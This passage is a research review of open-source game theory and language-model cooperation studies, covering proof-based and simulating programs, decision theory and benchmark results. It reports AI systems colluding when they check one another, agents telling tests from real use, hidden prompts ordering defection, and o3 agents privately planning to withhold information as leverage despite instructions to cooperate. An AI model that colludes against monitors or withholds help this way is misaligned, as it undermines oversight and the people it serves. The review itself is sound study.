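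A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms an earlier result that two FairBots that search only up to a maximum proof length still cooperate if that limit is high enough.

Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems more trusting than FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into this program, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. Since two FairBots cooperate, two of the reversed programs must defect. Duclaux and colleagues used the same symmetry to solve an open problem about what happens when FairBot meets the reversed program. The two must choose opposite actions, and FairBot never cooperates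 with a defector, so FairBot defects and the reversed program cooperates.

A simpler approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other and copies it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates outright. Every program earlier in the chain copies that choice, so two such programs always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

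The cost is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. If Bill submits it and Rose's program cooperates with probability x, Bill's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Rose's average payoff is then

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x,

which rises with x as long as ε is below one half. At 5%, she gets 1.1 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat has the same limit on how often it can forgive.

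| Program | Cooperates if | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the other program is identical | prior agreement on one text |
| Proof-based | it proves that the other will cooperate | code simple enough to prove things about, and time to search |
| Simulating | the other cooperates in the simulation, or with probability ε | a safe way to run the other program, which must not behave differently when simulated |

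In practice, analysing an unfamiliar program is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. The organisers of a 2014 tournament gave the programming language a built-in way to simulate opponents safely.

### What an agent can hide

All three programs assume that the code a player shows is the code that will act. This is a problem for LLM agents because much of their behaviour depends on billions of weights, which nobody knows how to read as a strategy, let alone prove theorems about. Their behaviour also depends on a prompt, which may contain a price limit or other instructions that the principal wants to keep private.

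Exact matching doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. A platform could check whether two agents have the same weights and prompt, then tell each agent the result. But agents for different principals usually have different prompts. If the platform left the private parts out of the comparison, a principal could put an instruction to defect in those parts.

Suppose Bill's published code passes each decision to a language model with a hidden prompt. If Rose's agent cooperates when it sees that code, Bill can change the prompt and get 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, only the outcomes of the original game's pure equilibria remain possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent from outside has the same weakness, because the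 agent's principal can change how it behaves in any situation the tests don't cover. Testing helps only if the agent can't tell a test from the real interaction.

Cooperation can still be rational when programs predict each other imperfectly. Suppose Rose's program has probability a of correctly predicting whether Bill's will cooperate, and cooperates if it predicts that Bill's will. Cooperating lowers Bill's payoff by 1 but raises the chance that Rose's program cooperates from 1 − a to a, which adds 2(2a − 1) to his expected payoff. Bill therefore does better if his program cooperates when a is above 3/4. More generally, he does better if cooperating raises the chance that Rose's program cooperates by more than 50 percentage points.

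In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and under replicator dynamics. They regard this as a possible danger. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and in that setting cooperation between the systems would be collusion.

### Language models that read and write strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every other name scrambled too.

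These figures are above 3/4, but the test did not measure what matters most to Bill and Rose. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes defection both count as cooperative, because the partner never defects. The strategies also came from a public library, and their programmers had no reason to mislead a reader, whereas someone trying to exploit Rose's agent would look for code that it misjudges.

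Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play matches of ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could read each other's code as they played, and the agents saw each other's previous programs before writing new ones. All the agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and some were also told either to avoid deception and exploitation or to deceive when it helped.

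The programs used each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents found that simple rules like tit-for-tat worked well, and these need only the history of play. Ten rounds with the same partner already give players a reason to cooperate, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-shot cooperation through readable code.

When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the results, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in that game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these results approximate program equilibria, but their analysis compares only three sets of instructions, while a true program equilibrium must withstand every program a player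 could submit.

Glass replaced code with short documents in ordinary language. In each round, one strategy could share 60 units equally with another or take them all, and the other had no say. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first strategy would do. Among nine strategies, the winner was "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of the 81 decisions, so the results did not depend much on the judge. Unlike exact matching, this method tolerates differences in wording.

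The conditions favoured cooperation, though. With Glass's payoffs, receiving a share was worth about five times what the giver lost, compared with twice in Bill and Rose's game. The judge carried out each strategy as written, so no player could publish one document and follow another. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are equally consistent with its text, and the judge chose sharing.

### Superrationality and the 3/4 threshold

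Two programs with identical code and identical inputs make the same choice, unless they use random numbers. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that expecting the other player to make the same choice can be enough for cooperation, even between people who cannot inspect each other or commit to anything. If Bill and Rose are both perfectly rational and face the same problem, they should reach the same answer. They would then get either 2 each or 1 each, so both should give. Hofstadter called this superrationality. When he put a similar game to 20 acquaintances, 14 defected.

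The argument can also work when the players are not certain to agree. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff given that the player takes it. Suppose Bill thinks that Rose's choice will match his with probability p, whichever choice he makes. His expected payoffs are

- giving: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- keeping: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

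Giving is better when 4p > 3, or p > 3/4.

The words "whichever choice he makes" are essential. Suppose Bill and Rose each independently keep their caps 90% of the time. Their choices match 82% of the time, which is above the threshold. But Rose gives 10% of the time whether Bill gives or keeps, so his choice is no evidence about hers, and he does better by keeping. As with readable code, her chance of giving must be at least 50 percentage points higher when he gives than when he keeps.

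### The causal objection

Readable code lets Rose's program respond to Bill's, but similarity alone gives Bill no way to affect Rose's choice. Causal decision theorists therefore reject the argument from similarity. They think Bill should consider only what his choice can bring about, and keeping is worth 1 more to him whatever Rose does.

An action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. If a gene made people wake up late and also caused heart attacks, getting up early would be some evidence of not having the gene, but forcing oneself out of bed would not lower the risk of a heart attack. A causal decision theorist would say that giving away the cap in order to receive one is the same mistake.

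Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that playing against someone similar to oneself resembles Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor offers a person an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer.

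One objection to the causal view is that evidential reasoners receive 2 each when they meet their own copies, while causal reasoners receive 1 each. Causal theorists answer that each cooperator would have received 3 by defecting, so the situation merely rewards irrationality. This answer is less convincing for exact copies, because neither can defect unless the other does too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which builds on that point. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. If Bill and Rose run the same procedure, a different output would change both choices, whereas getting up early would not change the gene. The argument is strongest for exact copies and much less clear for agents that merely tend to agree, because it is hard to say when two different procedures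 count as the same.

The disagreement matters less when someone chooses the agents' strategies in advance. A developer who writes one policy for two agents can cause both to cooperate, so a causal reasoner would also choose a cooperative one. Glass argues that strategies others can read reward functional rather than causal reasoning. But a player's choice of strategy affects the players who read it, so a causal reasoner would also submit a conditional strategy.

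### How models respond to a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma with Bill and Rose's payoffs. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own points and gave a percentage score for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own. The score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model made ten decisions at each score.

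Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and GPT-4o chose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, but never cooperated at higher scores. One of its explanations for defecting at 100% was that both players would recognise defection as the dominant action and therefore both defect.

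The models that cooperated often read a score of s as the chance that the other agent would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so the threshold is 1/2 rather than 3/4. The two thresholds are equivalent because the other agent is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the model does, whether it has a 1/2 chance of copying the model and otherwise defects or a 3/4 chance of matching either choice.

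Some of the models' behaviour fits this calculation well. With more reasoning, Gemini's switch to cooperation became sharper. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 instead of 2, and T rose by the same amount, the calculated threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the total for both players.

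But the wording also mattered. When the prompt described how different the agents were ("20% different") instead of how similar ("80% similar"), Gemma stopped cooperating except at 0% different, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Similarity should also help in larger groups. Suppose each other member of a public goods game copies a player's choice with probability s and otherwise contributes nothing. Contributing then earns the player more than withholding under the same condition as with Hintze and Adami's copying agents, with s in place of the agents' share. With k = 2, the threshold for s is 33% in a group of four and 49% in a group of 64, so group size matters much less than it does for reciprocity. The models cooperated less than these thresholds suggest. In a group of three with k = 1.5, where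 the threshold is 50%, Gemini cooperated at high rates when s was 60% or more, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated.

### Where the score comes from

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts what the other agent will do in the game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also told models that their scores came from particular tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and exam questions. As a control, it told them that some scores came from coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent.

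The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when these came from random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The prompt partly explains this. It asked models to think hard about how important the test was, but it also stated that the score measured how similarly the two agents reasoned about strategic problems. A model that believed this had a reason to cooperate.

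The study then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models. The usual measure was how often two models gave the same answer. Another version had each model read the other's answers and explanations and judge how similar the two models were. Almost all scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, on which the models' answers agreed much less, though models that read each other's explanations still judged themselves highly similar.

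This suggests that models overestimate their similarity to one another, although they made these judgements without seeing their own answers. They also gave lower scores when they saw the other model's answers without its explanations, so a similar style of explanation may have misled them.

Agreement on a test doesn't show that another agent will cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every similarity score, so a model that cooperates with it because they agree on moral questions gets a payoff of 0. A principal could exploit this by sending an agent that gives the usual answers on tests and then defects.

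When the models played each other with these scores, the average payoff depended heavily on the test:

| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision-theory questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Each player scores 1 under mutual defection and 2 under mutual cooperation, so the best scores in the first column recovered a little over 70% of the possible gain. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses these scores to rank similarity second among cooperation mechanisms, just above mediation. But the ranking compares results for the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts all recovered more of the gain than similarity did here. Even that comparison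 is rough, because the two studies used different models.

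## How far play in test games predicts deployed agents

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues ran without a mechanism, but it cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's study. Both results can be correct because they measure the model's responses to different prompts. A firm deciding whether to let the model deal with its suppliers could draw the wrong conclusion from either result, since its own prompt would probably differ from both.

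### Why the headline rates conflict

The two prompts share little except the order of the payoffs:

| | CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma | Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | one | ten, with the number announced |
| T, R, P, S | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Stated goal | "maximize your total points" | none in the example prompt |
| Names of the actions | A0 and A1 | a random pair of letters, such as J and F |
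| Answer | a probability for each action | one action |

A model that defects in CoopEval is following its instructions. Affonso's example prompt contains the rules, the history and a request for a choice but states no goal, so the model has to supply its own.

The number of rounds explains part of the gap. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation in Affonso's games fell to 32% in the tenth round, where the incentives are the same as in a one-shot game. Repetition therefore seems to account for about half of the 69%. Some of the remaining 32% may be habit, since a model that has reciprocated cooperation for nine rounds may continue to cooperate in the tenth.

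The missing goal may explain much of the rest. Affonso planned versions with different stated goals but did not run them at scale. Better evidence comes from the collective-risk game, where Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped contributing at zero risk once the prompt stated that only its own payoff mattered. GPT-4o's results also support this explanation. It almost always cooperated when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, but only about half the time in CoopEval, which gave it a goal and used the same payoffs apart from scale. However, CoopEval also told it to reason step by step, which Li and Shirado found reduced its cooperation.

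Affonso's rates also cover more than the prisoner's dilemma. In one of the ten games, players decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Staying home is the better choice when the bar is full, so it isn't necessarily a sacrifice. But Affonso's overview figure labels the averages as prisoner's dilemma rates, which makes them look more comparable with other studies than they are. The averages are also imprecise for the larger models. The 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 is based on 72 trials and has a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 79%.

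An average cooperation rate for "language models" depends on which models a study includes. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across generations of Google's, so a rate measured on one version is also weak evidence about its successor, which may replace it within months.

### The same payoffs with a story

Deployed agents seldom receive a table of payoffs. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories instead. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks, and had GPT-5.1 pair the risks involving several parties with suitable games and write a story for each pairing. In one story, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story describes all four outcomes in words, and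 each side's preferences among them form a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

Each model played against itself, with one decision per story. The last column shows how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff:

| Game | Stories | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
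| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |
| All | 1,535 | 61% |

Cobben and colleagues describe the remaining 39% as failures to choose socially beneficial actions. For an agent that serves one principal, the kind of failure depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects does what is best for its principal, whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, two agents that choose the safe option leave both principals worse off than they could have been. In the battle of the sexes, 47% is about what two players choosing at random would achieve, so the models had found no way to settle on an outcome. Even the 80% in pure coordination partly reflects a habit of picking the first option. In a version with numerical payoffs, shuffling the order of the options reduced the rate by 10.5 points.

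The stories had a large effect. When Cobben and colleagues removed them from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time on average. Keeping the stories and adding numbers had a smaller effect. It lowered the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models, including Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 family, but the rate hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

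Seven models appear in both this study and Affonso's, which makes it possible to check whether the two tests at least rank models alike:

| Model | Affonso: cooperation in ten games | Cobben and colleagues: mutual cooperation in prisoner's dilemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
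| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The two Claude models cooperate often in both tests. The two Gemini models fall from the middle of the ranking in Affonso's games to the bottom in the stories, where the other three models overtake them. Gemini 3 Pro's result makes sense, because it never cooperated in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, and a story with one decision has no later round either. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in the repeated games, so repetition can't explain their results, and the stories probably made the difference. Someone who used Affonso's rates to choose a cooperative model for a single high-stakes decision might prefer Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5 Mini, which would be the wrong choice judging by the stories.

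The stories still differ from an agent's work because the model has no tools and chooses only once, between two labelled options, after reading a text that spells out the consequences. Cobben and colleagues also checked the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour. They found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

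Rankings of remedies don't carry over reliably either. In CoopEval, contracts did best. Cobben and colleagues added to each story a paragraph describing one of five arrangements, and contracts raised the rate of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points, while a mediator raised it by 31. The two studies use the same names for different things. The mediator in the stories only gives advice, like the traffic light described earlier, so in theory it shouldn't change play in a prisoner's dilemma. But the overall rate with a mediator was 93%. Almost a third of the stories are prisoner's dilemmas, so the models must have cooperated in at least three quarters of those. They seem to have followed the advice whether or not it served their side.

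In chicken, contracts raised the share of games that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, because models often went straight after reading that the other side would swerve. Non-binding messages also raised it, to 26%.

### When helping costs nothing

If incentives fully explained poor cooperation, agents that share a goal and lose nothing by helping should cooperate almost perfectly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with eight models from 2025. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times without penalty. It keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

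The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and sending information earns the sender nothing. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent between helping and refusing. Under Hao and colleagues' weighted payoff, helping is the better choice whenever the weight on self-interest is below 1. The agents therefore have no temptation to refuse and no reason to fear exploitation.

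The best policy is simply to request everything that is missing, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy finished 204, slightly more because information spreads as the agents share it.

None of the models came close to the optimum in five runs each. OpenAI's o3 finished 34 tasks on average, or 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini finished 103, or 50%. A low total could mean that the agents would not help or that they were bad at the work. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange at a time.

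When software makes the requests, it asks the listed holders for every missing piece, and the agents only have to answer. A low score then suggests that they withhold information or send it late. When software gives the answers, every request gets a prompt and truthful reply. A low score then suggests that the agents ask for too little or don't submit finished work. The figures are percentages of the optimum:

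| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the clearest contrast. o3 reached 95% when software answered its requests, so it could ask for what it needed and submit the results. Its groups failed because the agents didn't supply one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily supplied others but was poor at making requests or submitting tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did badly both at supplying others and at making requests and submitting tasks.

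The test separates the two causes less clearly for o3-mini. Without automation, it answered 95% of requests, which does not suggest unwillingness to help, but when software made the requests, its output fell from 50% to 17% of the optimum. The software may have produced more requests than the agents could handle well. A low score under automation can therefore reflect overload as well as a refusal to help. The same may be true of GPT-5-mini, whose output also fell, by half.

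The private notes that agents wrote before acting also support the case against o3. Yadav and colleagues classified 8,807 of these notes and found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Yadav and colleagues interpret such notes as evidence of deliberate choices by agents that understood the objective. But senders keep any information they send, so the second agent had either misunderstood the rules or carried over an assumption from ordinary trade.

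Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **Explicit instructions** to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%.
- **A bonus** of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the optimum.
- **Hiding information**, including the other agents' revenues, raised o3-mini's output by 29% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

They conclude that instructions help models that lack competence, while bonuses help those that are unwilling. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5-mini was in the unwilling group in the earlier test but gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. That isn't surprising, because the instructions also told agents to send whatever others requested.

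The experiment shows that agents can fail to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict, so incentives can't fully explain these failures. A company that runs several agents therefore can't ensure cooperation just by giving them all the same goal. Incentives still matter, since a bonus worth a tenth of a task had a large effect on o3.

There is weaker evidence for the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and output was 0.16. With so few models, that is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

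### Unfamiliar partners

Yadav and colleagues tested groups made up of copies of one model, and most of Cobben and colleagues' tests paired a model with itself. Self-play avoids having to test every combination of models, but agents that work for different principals will often run on different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of best outcomes was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A model can therefore score high in self-play and still be easy for others to exploit.

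In a 2024 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the main difficulty was dealing with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. The contest used Concordia, software that simulates social situations in ordinary language, to run five scenarios: pub choice among friends, haggling over a price, state formation, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Contestants wrote the code that organised an agent's memory and prompts. The organisers supplied the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a better one.

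Contestants practised on public scenarios but were ranked on new ones, with partners they had not seen. In some scenarios, most of the group ran the contestant's agent and a minority followed another strategy, which tested whether a cooperative group could withstand outsiders. In others, the contestant's agent was in the minority and had to recognise and adapt to the group's customs. The five best agents then played one another to decide the winner.

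Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled when cooperation required them to persuade others or enforce a norm. Matrix games hardly test either ability, because the players usually can't talk to each other. The contest's organisers chose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding mutual gains, so a good score shows that an agent can cooperate when it benefits from doing so, but not what it would do if it could gain more by exploiting its partner. The agents are also two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

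Many deployed agents will also deal with people, who may treat an agent differently from how they would treat another person. In a 2026 experiment with repeated play, people cooperated about 15 percentage points less with artificial agents than with human partners. Those agents were not language models, and people might respond differently to a partner that can explain itself or make promises. But if the difference also applies to language models, reciprocal agents will meet more defection from people than they did in tests against other models, so they will cooperate less than those tests suggest.

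### Whether simple games are still worth running

A sceptic could argue that we would learn little from more prisoner's dilemma studies. Models have met the game many times in training, so a test may partly measure whether they recognise it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their models did best in that game. The measured cooperation rates also change by tens of percentage points with the wording. And the test gives the model a payoff table, whereas a deployed agent has to notice that another agent needs something, or work out what each side stands to gain, before it can choose whether to cooperate.

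Simple games can also miss behaviour that appears when agents have more freedom. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents being tested in July 2026 coordinated without being prompted to, some to their own disadvantage. Near-universal defection in one-shot games gave no reason to expect this.

Defenders of simple games can reply that these games isolate causes. When an agent turns down an offer in a real negotiation, an observer often can't tell whether the refusal was shrewd, selfish or a mistake. In a payoff table the best action is known, so a researcher can change one condition and attribute the difference in behaviour to it. This let Huynh and colleagues tell that contributions at zero risk were a waste, and let Li and Shirado measure the effect of switching Claude's reasoning on. Yadav and colleagues' experiment is convincing for the same reason. It looks more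 like office work than a matrix game does, but they removed every conflict of interest, so they could rule out temptation as the cause.

The sceptic is right about studies that only report another cooperation rate. The reply is persuasive for studies that vary one condition at a time, although their results may not apply widely. For example, reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in GPT-4o but barely changed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

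Researchers could test whether simple games predict behaviour at work by putting many models through both. Affonso's study and Yadav and colleagues' have four models in common, which allows a very rough first comparison. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated six times as often as GPT-5 Mini in Affonso's games but finished less than a sixth as many tasks in Yadav and colleagues' study, largely because it was bad at requesting and submitting. When software made the requests, so that only the agents' answers mattered, GPT-5 Mini did worst of the four, as it had in Affonso's games. The games may therefore have measured something about its willingness to help, but they did not predict which model would finish more tasks.
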